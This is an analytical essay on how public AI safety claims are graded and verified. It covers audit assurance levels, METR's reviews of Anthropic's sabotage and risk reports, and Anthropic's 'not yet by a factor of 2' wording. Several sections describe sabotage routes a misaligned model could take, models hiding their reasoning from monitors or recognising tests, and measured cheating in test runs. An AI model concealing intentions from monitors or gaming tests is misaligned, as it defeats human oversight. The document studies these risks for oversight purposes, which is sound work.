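Safeguards and residual risk get the largest weight because Samadi thinks many public safety claims fail on this point. A developer may describe a danger and a threshold well, but then list its safeguards without showing how much risk they remove.

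The reader then adds a separate label for confidence in the evidence. "High" means the methods and thresholds are public and outsiders have seriously challenged or repeated the work. "Medium" means readers can inspect the methods but important evidence remains inside the company. "Low" means the claim depends mainly on redacted, unspecified or promised evidence. Samadi labels the OpenAI passage Medium.

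The score of 61 rates what OpenAI disclosed publicly, not how safe its models are or whether it kept its promise. A company could score well by candidly describing a dangerous model, while one that did careful work in private could get a modest score, because Samadi gives little or no credit for anything the public document leaves out. A redaction can earn partial credit if the company explains what it withheld and why.

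### Whether a number is too precise

One objection is that a score such as 61 suggests more precision than eight rough opinions can provide. Samadi partly agrees, calling the weights "intentionally approximate" and warning that the score is not a certificate. The weights matter little in his example, since equal weights would give 62.5.

The ratings matter more, because moving one rating by a single step changes the total by between 2.5 and 4.5 points. If each rating independently had a 50% chance of being one step off, too high as often as too low, the total would typically be wrong by about 6 points. Two documents would then have to differ by about 18 points before a reader could be fairly sure that one was better. A lenient reader who rated everything one step too high would add 25 points. Samadi reports no second reader's ratings, whereas the researchers who scored system cards against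 STREAM had two people score most tests.

Adding the category scores together causes a bigger problem. A claim with full marks in seven categories and no capability evidence would score 86. Samadi insists that the parts must connect, for instance that a threat model must lead to a test, but the formula lets a company make up for a missing part with good marks elsewhere. The NeurIPS tiers avoid this because a claim that outsiders can't check can't be used to justify a release, however well it is explained.

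So the objection defeats the total score but not the eight ratings. Someone who thinks OpenAI deserved a 1 for safeguards can argue for it by pointing to the passage, which is more useful than arguing about whether the framework should score 61 or 57.

Grades given in words, like numerical ones, can leave out important detail. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines OpenAI's 2024 tests of how well GPT-4o could change people's political opinions. The system card's headline was "Persuasion Score: Medium". OpenAI had rated voice conversations and recordings as low risk, while text had only "marginally" crossed into medium. In text, the AI was no more persuasive overall than professional human writers, though it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. Its voice recordings had 78% of the effect of human ones, and a week later the effect had almost vanished. OpenAI reported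 all of these results, but the label "Medium" omits most of them.

### Four levels of assurance for audits

The third proposal is to grade how thoroughly an outsider has checked a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Financial auditors already similarly distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance.

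| Level | What the auditors do | What they could conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, mostly through its programming interface | Our tests found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need better elicitation; gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months examining several systems, internal records and staff | We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs |
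| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Check hardware and records continuously and inspect sites without warning | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

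Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought that nobody could yet carry out an AAL-4 audit and that AAL-3 would be very difficult at best. They thought these audits might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

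A high level means readers can be more confident in the auditors' conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. An AAL-3 audit could establish, for example, that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit.

They worry most about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion about a whole company that is true of only one part. For example, an auditor might approve the main product while the company uses a riskier model internally. Or the company might relax a filter after the test, so that the conclusion no longer applies to what people use. They therefore want every finding to list the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to expire when these change materially.

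The levels avoid the false precision of a score out of 100, but each one combines several factors, including time, access, methods and the auditors' independence. A team with AAL-2 access but only three weeks to use it would not fit neatly into any level.

### Three verdicts on one sentence

The three schemes can reach quite different verdicts on the same claim. One example is Anthropic's judgement, held "with some uncertainty" in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" for novel weapons.

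The NeurIPS rules don't apply to system cards, but they would if Anthropic put the sentence in a conference paper. The sentence makes a normative claim about a threshold, and Anthropic could hardly publish all of its test materials on new weapons. If a confidential panel examined the materials and agreed with the claim, the sentence could stay with the label "Confidentially Reviewed". If Anthropic refused the review, it would have to delete the conclusion or present it only as background.

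The sentence scores badly on Samadi's rubric when it stands alone. A strict reader might give it 3 for scope, 2 each for the threat model, the threshold and the admission of uncertainty, 1 each for evidence and governance, and 0 for safeguards and monitoring. That comes to 31 out of 100. But Samadi lets readers leave out irrelevant categories, and a claim that a model lacks an ability does not depend on safeguards. Without that category, the score is 31 out of 82, or 38%. The confidence label would be Low because the sentence names no evidence. Both grades would probably rise if the reader also counted the card's account of its tests.

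The sentence has no assurance level because it is the company's own judgement. METR also tested the model, but on AI research rather than biology. MCNAIR's review of the biological judgement appears to rely on published material, so it would not count as an audit either. An AAL-1 auditor could report finding no sign that the model can stand in for rare weapons experts. The auditor would need AAL-2 access to confirm that Anthropic had run its tests properly.

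These verdicts are compatible because they measure different things. The NeurIPS tier depends on who could check the evidence, Samadi's score depends on how well the company explains its claim, and the assurance level depends on how closely an outsider has looked. A company could get a high score from Samadi for clearly describing tests that no outsider has seen, so a reader would want at least two of the three verdicts.

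All three could also miss a gradual weakening of the claim. In June, Anthropic had already called its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than before. As of September, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from late May, according to MCNAIR. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so "below CB-2" may have meant slightly different things in June and September. A reader who saw the same tag on both cards might think nothing had changed.

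No published safety claim appears to carry any of these tags, apart from the examples in the proposals themselves. AAL-1 is the most likely to be used, because it largely describes existing work. Brundage and colleagues place some recent assessments at that level, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens it to the outside testing that AI companies already use. But no completed audit seems to carry an AAL label. Brundage's new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), can't supply one because it sets standards and leaves the audits to others, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

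## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews, October 2025 to May 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the fullest public records of an outsider checking a claim with a stated scope against confidential evidence. METR reviewed three such claims between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time, it judged separately whether Anthropic's conclusion was right and whether Anthropic had argued for it well. The two verdicts differed in the third review.

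### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model working inside an AI company might, for example, skew safety research, hide a backdoor in code or poison the training data of its successors.

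The definition excludes harm in which a person's malicious intent plays a central part. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that the same model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, so quoting "very low" without the word "sabotage" would have given a false impression of the model. Anthropic put no number on "very low" because it did not think it understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

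Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) described six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. Despite the title, Anthropic said it was setting out the existing level of risk, not making a safety case.

Anthropic combined arguments based on inability, propensity, safeguards and its experience with earlier models. It warned that substantially weakening any one of these arguments could substantially raise the risk. It also listed thirteen assumptions, each with examples of what would cast doubt on it for a later model. The table gives one example for each kind of argument.

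| Kind of argument | Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | What could undermine it for a later model |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It often makes clear errors on tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it can't reliably cover its tracks on complex ones | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on a test of sabotage skills |
| Propensity | It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across conversations | A new audit finds worrying goals |
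| Safeguards | Incomplete but useful monitoring and security limit what it can do | Anthropic uses a model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does |
| Continuity | It differs only moderately from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which people had used widely without serious incident | A new model gets at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |

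Anthropic applied these conditions and decided that its claim covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Such conditions are the eighth part of a scoped claim, but outsiders can check few of the ones Anthropic set. For example, they can't count how many Anthropic employees are able to watch an AI model, though they could learn from the news that a government had begun to rely heavily on one.

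Anthropic then assessed nine routes to catastrophe. For each, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be, and rated the obstacles as strong, moderate or weak. It was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets to harm Anthropic, though it also considered this the route furthest from a catastrophe.

### What METR could check in October 2025

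METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared: the unredacted report, an internal critique by its stress-testing team, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and its evidence that Opus 4 was below the relevant capability threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training.

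One item on the checklist led to a correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises harmful thoughts in the reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4's training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

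METR agreed that the risk from both models was very low. Its main disagreement was about how much a model can hide. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that keeping quiet about a bad goal, or noticing a test, might be simple enough to do without written reasoning, though it considered this unlikely in Opus 4. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version raised three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had rewritten the passages in question.

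METR relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into the previous model, which it couldn't verify. It also wanted to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed to interview only one. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR could not publish the answers.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria:

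- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons given in public.
- **Balance:** whether the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality:** whether the hidden text bears on any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements.

METR found the redactions small and reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one, so readers know that nothing else was removed. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment were the estimates of computing power and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The review helps less with the estimates, because METR had to accept them from Anthropic and the public has to rely on METR's reading of them.

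### The Opus 4.6 report and the March 2026 review

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below its threshold for automated AI research. It had promised sabotage reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying solely on increasingly subjective judgements about the threshold (Anthropic, 2026). The first was its February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

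Anthropic again rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", although it now rated some of the obstacles lower. It had called governments' limited use of Opus 4 a strong obstacle to the model skewing government decisions, and monitoring a moderate one. For Opus 4.6, it rated limited use as a moderate obstacle and monitoring as a weak one.

METR wrote two reviews of this report, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The first covers the text METR received on 11 February, and the second covers a version that Anthropic revised in response and sent on 3 March. METR (2026) recommends the first because it assesses the report as originally received. Readers of only the second would learn less about how well Anthropic argues before anyone corrects it.

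METR agreed with the overall verdict but had two major disagreements with the argument. One concerned Anthropic's tests of the model's dispositions, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios that the model might have recognised as tests. Anthropic had also missed some minor misbehaviour. In its own tests, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it used different software and checks for the two models. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from such tests.

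METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in the verdict if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, and METR thought publishing the redacted text would not have improved the public's understanding much. Anthropic cited public safety as the reason for one redaction, and METR thought the company should have cited operational security as well. METR also thought Anthropic could have released part of another redacted passage with little downside.

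Anthropic also gave METR information beyond the redacted text. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.5 to score every training environment for whether it might encourage a model to seek power, and reported that none scored above 18 out of 100. Anthropic privately told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of environments and that people had looked at those instead, which largely reassured METR. It also disclosed errors in a test of covert sabotage, on which Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

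After the revisions, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones, but it still objected to a gap in the scope. In the pilot, Anthropic's claim had applied only if no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic dropped this condition for Opus 4.6, and METR wanted it back.

### The May 2026 review: right conclusion, inadequate evidence

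In late February, Anthropic published its first company-wide Risk Report. Its section on automated research covers the risk that AI could speed up work on weapons, or on AI itself, faster than governments and companies can adapt. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low, because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating this research.

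Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's independent work had become too easy to be informative, so it again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several flaws in the survey.

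The survey's most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result as if they had all put it at 1%. The introduction stated that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up with the five people who initially gave more worrying answers, which could have biased the result towards low risk, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Based on its earlier experiments, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

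METR also found a gap in the reasoning, since ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger of enormously faster progress. Even if every employee was right, progress could still speed up that much if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

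A conclusion is supported if the evidence as a whole favours it, wherever that evidence comes from, whereas an argument is adequate if the evidence that the developer presents would be enough by itself. In May, METR found Anthropic's conclusion supported but its argument inadequate. If METR had said only that it agreed with Anthropic, readers would not have learned that the survey was weak. If it had said only that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, they would have been led to think that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

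The difference matters most for the next model. METR could draw on months of public use only because it was writing months after the release. A company deciding whether to release a new model has no such record, and a model used only internally may never have one. If Anthropic repeated the survey with a model much closer to the threshold, the answers could be just as reassuring. Experience can also be evidence that a company's models are less safe. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

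Anthropic wrote in its February report that none of the survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted again had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to make small corrections to the report, fixing the count and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it withdrew one significant and one minor issue in its updated review. It did not change its verdict on the evidence, because the survey was weak evidence even when summarized accurately.

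### Who controls the review

Anthropic could read all three reviews before METR published them, under a nondisclosure agreement. It could also veto publication of the two 2026 reviews. METR could say throughout that a review was under way, so Anthropic could not easily have hidden a veto. Anthropic requested no changes in October or May. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training.

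An unfavourable verdict on the evidence appeared in May, which is some sign that the veto had little effect, but outsiders still can't tell whether the veto made METR more cautious. METR wants future publication reviews to cover only confidential details. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says reviewers under its formal process will be free to publish anything else, including concerns about the company's conduct.

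That formal process is required in only two situations. One is when a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that prevent outside readers from meaningfully judging its conclusions. Williams and Freund called the threshold "a very high bar", and the company or its overseers decide whether a report meets each condition. The other is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, asks for a review, as it has been able to do since April 2026.

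Anthropic also selects the reviewer, with the trust's approval. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers will see a report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. That deadline may be difficult to meet, since the October review took about ten weeks.

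No other developer appears to publish regular risk reports of this kind with outside reviews. Google DeepMind's scheming case, which outsiders also reviewed, covered one model and one type of danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR wrote the report, so it doesn't give critics a comparable claim by Google, Meta or OpenAI to test.

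## Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" statement of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second company-wide Risk Report, which has 186 pages and covers the risks from its models as of 15 July. Part of it covered automated research, the subject on which METR had found the February report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic wrote in the public text that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

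Anthropic's statement is unusually exact for a safety claim and may well have been true. But METR also read a private version of the report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

### Why the number two mattered

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as they otherwise would.

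The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the speed of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with a simple model. Capabilities depend on better methods and on computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers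 would have to work four to nine times as fast. A company could therefore truthfully report that its staff were five times as productive and that its progress had not yet doubled in speed.

Anthropic's plans for the threshold include recording critical development work and using AI to search those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably conclude that these measures were not yet due.

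The threshold's wording was new, and Anthropic lists the update among the policy changes covered in the August report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new version harder to parse but acceptable. He also predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

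### What the private version contained

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. (A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the results show up in finished models. METR had urged Anthropic in May to report more evidence of this kind.)

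At a factor of 1.97, a year's work yields 23.6 months of baseline progress, about 11 days less than at a factor of 2. At 1.2, it yields 14.4 months. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true in both cases, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic was far from the threshold or almost at it.

Readers also could not tell how likely the statement was to be wrong. If the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of 10%, which is an invented figure, there would be about a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but it still considered a factor above 2 plausible.

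SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" about its conclusion that it had not met the threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, also notes the lower confidence and links it to tests that had become too easy. A careful reader could therefore tell that Anthropic's confidence had fallen, but not that its central estimate was almost at the threshold.

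The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. The report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index of combined benchmark results. Mowshowitz equates this with about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and gave it fewer general skills.

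### METR's verdicts

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger is large. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

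METR's view was therefore close to what Anthropic had written in private, and the organizations differed mainly over what to tell the public. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic has a reasonable case for some of its secrecy. In METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. But he said the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research.

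This is a good reason to withhold training metrics, since a competitor could learn from them what works. It is a weaker reason to prefer "less than two" to "just under two", because neither phrase reveals any methods. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment, and doesn't appear to have explained the August wording separately.

METR had checked another part of the August report less thoroughly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions. For the November review, METR also had extensive other private data, and it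 could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything that its findings depended on. "METR reviewed the August report" is true of both sections, but it would mislead readers about how closely METR had examined the one on misalignment.

### The November filing

Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus for its planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

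The last version also dropped the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold". That sentence described Anthropic's decisions, so it would have stayed true for as long as the company put off making one, however fast its research was going.

The declaration does not prove the August statement was false, since the company based it on expectations rather than observations of current models. The day before, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

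The policy covers the acceleration Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, but "not yet by a factor of 2" describes only what it had observed. In August, readers also needed to know whether the company expected to reach a factor of 2 soon. Even in November, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Cotra concluded on 6 November, four days before the declaration, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted assessment.

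### How a true statement can mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how people communicate more than they literally say. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating by being informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. They infer whatever would make the speaker's words fit that assumption, and Grice called such an inference an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher recommending a student for a philosophy job writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because a cooperative teacher would have mentioned anything good about his philosophy.

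Readers of the August statement could reason similarly. Anthropic presumably had an estimate, and a cooperative writer would have mentioned it if it had been almost exactly at the threshold, so the true figure was probably some way below two. Grice's test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction. Anthropic could have written "not yet by a factor of 2, though only just", so readers inferred a comfortable margin that Anthropic never asserted.

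There are two reasons to think the implicature was weak. First, the word "yet" suggests that the company was heading towards a factor of two. Second, a reader who knew the policy might have wanted to know only whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, not how far away it was. For that reader, the problem is overconfidence. Grice also expected speakers not to assert things without adequate evidence, and a flat "not yet" is too strong for a company that privately considers the opposite plausible.

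Psychologists use the word "paltering" for deliberately misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, mostly about negotiation. In one example, a negotiating partner asks a company's manager about next year's sales. The manager expects no growth, but replies truthfully that sales have grown consistently for ten years. In a survey of 184 executives, more than half said they had paltered in at least some of their negotiations.

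In the experiments, negotiators who paltered tended to get better deals than those who were open, but they risked deadlock and damage to their reputations if the other side found out. Those who had paltered stressed that they had told the truth, while the people they had misled stressed the false impression and judged paltering more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question.

These results come from bargaining between individuals, so they may not apply to a company's risk report. Paltering also requires an intention to mislead, and a writer can mislead unintentionally by shortening a careful sentence. There is no public evidence that Anthropic intended to mislead. It gave the private version to an outside evaluator who was likely to notice the difference. Mowshowitz, often a critic of such reports, thought this one disclosed a lot of alarming information that the company did not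 have to reveal.

### Other true claims that can mislead

AI companies have published similar claims about other risks. Each example in the table could be entirely true.

| Form | Example | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| A bound near the threshold | Anthropic's research was accelerating, but "not yet by a factor of 2" | The company was well below two |
| A favourable threat actor | Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not significantly help attackers with low to medium resources to make certain weapons | It could not help well-funded attackers either |
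| An excluded route | Anthropic said in 2025 that its model weights were "highly protected", under a standard that excluded many insiders | Its own staff could not steal them |
| An outdated model version | Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | The rating covered its newest model |

A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, explains that Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who read only the claim would have missed that it excluded a more capable model.

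In every example but the first, the company or its reviewer had stated the limitation, so a diligent reader could find it. The danger is that someone will repeat the claim without the limitation. In the first example, even someone who read all 186 pages could not have found the central estimate if it was only in the private version.

A lower bound can be just as uninformative. A few weeks after the August report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of "at least" 1.5-fold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That estimate would be true whether the speed-up was 1.5-fold or threefold.

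A safety claim can leave out a risk by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, about 400,000 a day, while its bioweapon filters were off, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company could not have listed this route as an exclusion in February because it did not know that the filters were off. It revised its February verdict on the risk after it found out.

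### What would have made the statement clearer

The simplest remedy would have been to publish the estimate with its uncertainty. Anthropic could have written: "Our central estimate is just under two. We think it is more likely too high than too low, but the true factor could plausibly be above two." This wording uses only what Brinsa reports from the private version, and it includes the point most favourable to the company.

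A numerical range would be better still, though readers might learn little from a very wide one. Anthropic could also have stated the probability that it had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not check a single estimate, such as 30%, but over many estimates they could see whether the company was regularly too optimistic.

Another option is to treat a threshold as passed when a company cannot rule that out, as OpenAI and Anthropic have already done when applying safeguards for a biological threshold. Under this rule, a company that found it plausible that it had passed the factor of two would have acted as if it had. This would cause false alarms, probably including this one if most of the researchers were right about July. It would also reduce the temptation to argue over estimates just below the threshold, such as 1.97.

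The other forms in the table can be fixed by putting the limitation in the same sentence as the claim. "Highly protected against outside thieves, but not against many of our own staff" is harder to misquote than a claim whose exclusion appears in a separate policy. A company can't list every exclusion, and a long list would hide the important ones, but it could reasonably name those that might change a reader's decision, such as a more capable model already in use.

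An outside reviewer could also compare the public and private wording before publication. METR made this comparison, but its review appeared twelve weeks after the report, when Anthropic was days from declaring the threshold met. Checking a few key sentences would take much less time than a full review. The reviewer would have to judge whether the public and private versions would leave readers with roughly the same belief, which is different from checking whether each sentence is true.

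California's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk could apply to some such statements, but a company whose central estimate was below two could probably rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Regulators and journalists might get further by asking, "What is your central estimate, and how likely is it that you are already above two?" A company could decline to answer, but it would have more difficulty misleading people with a true answer.

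## Singapore's information card for chatbots

Since July 2026, Singapore's government has encouraged organisations that offer chatbots to the public to publish a "chatbot info card". The card explains in plain language what the chatbot is for, how safe it is, what happens to users' data and where to report a problem. It is meant for chatbot users, few of whom will read a much longer document such as a system card or a 186-page risk report.

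### From test results to an information card

Josephine Teo (2024), Singapore's minister for digital development, set out the original plan in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week*. The first part would have developers and deployers tell users about the data behind a model or app, its test results and its remaining risks. Teo compared this to the leaflet in a box of medicine. The second part would set out what to test for before release, such as false statements, toxic language and bias. She compared this to the label showing that a household appliance has passed a test, and asked what a developer should have to test to earn one. Damazo-Santos (2024), in *Singapore to introduce transparency, testing guidelines for generative AI*, also compared the plan to safety labelling on consumer products.

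By May 2026 the government was talking about "nutrition labels". The digital development ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that it was consulting companies, partly to learn how such information could shape users' behaviour. Later that month Teo said that Singapore might start with a voluntary framework and then see how well the labels worked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding 'nutrition labels'* (2026).

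The voluntary guidelines that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published on 20 July are narrower than the 2024 plan. Their information card keeps the idea of a leaflet from Teo's speech, but they omit the label that a developer would earn by passing tests. The guidelines are for organisations that deploy chatbots, not for the developers of the underlying models, because most people encounter generative AI through an app. Deployers need not publish test scores, though a footnote encourages them to test their applications and refers them to IMDA's other guidance. Singapore has continued its work on testing separately. It has proposed an international standard for benchmarks and red-teaming, according to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA rolls out transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*.

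### Four questions and a minimum answer

IMDA interviewed local chatbot users and settled on four questions:

- **What can I use it for?** The deployer lists the chatbot's tasks, its limitations and any prohibited uses or age limits.
- **How reliable and safe is it?** This covers the main risks, the safeguards against them and the precautions users should take.
- **What happens to my data?** Users should learn what the deployer collects, who sees it, whether it goes into training and how to opt out.
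- **How do I report a problem?** The deployer gives a contact and explains how it will respond.

Deployers should make at least one "substantive disclosure" under each question, meaning a concrete statement that users can act on. A statement like "We take safety seriously" does not count on its own. IMDA's example for the second question is that the chatbot can make factual errors, so users should check its answers before relying on them for important decisions.

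This rule excludes the emptiest safety claims, but the minimum is still low. Users can act on the warning about factual errors, but it would apply to any chatbot. The maker of a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, could give the same warning without mentioning emotional dependence. IMDA names addiction and self-harm as important risks for such products, but lets deployers decide what to disclose beyond the minimum.

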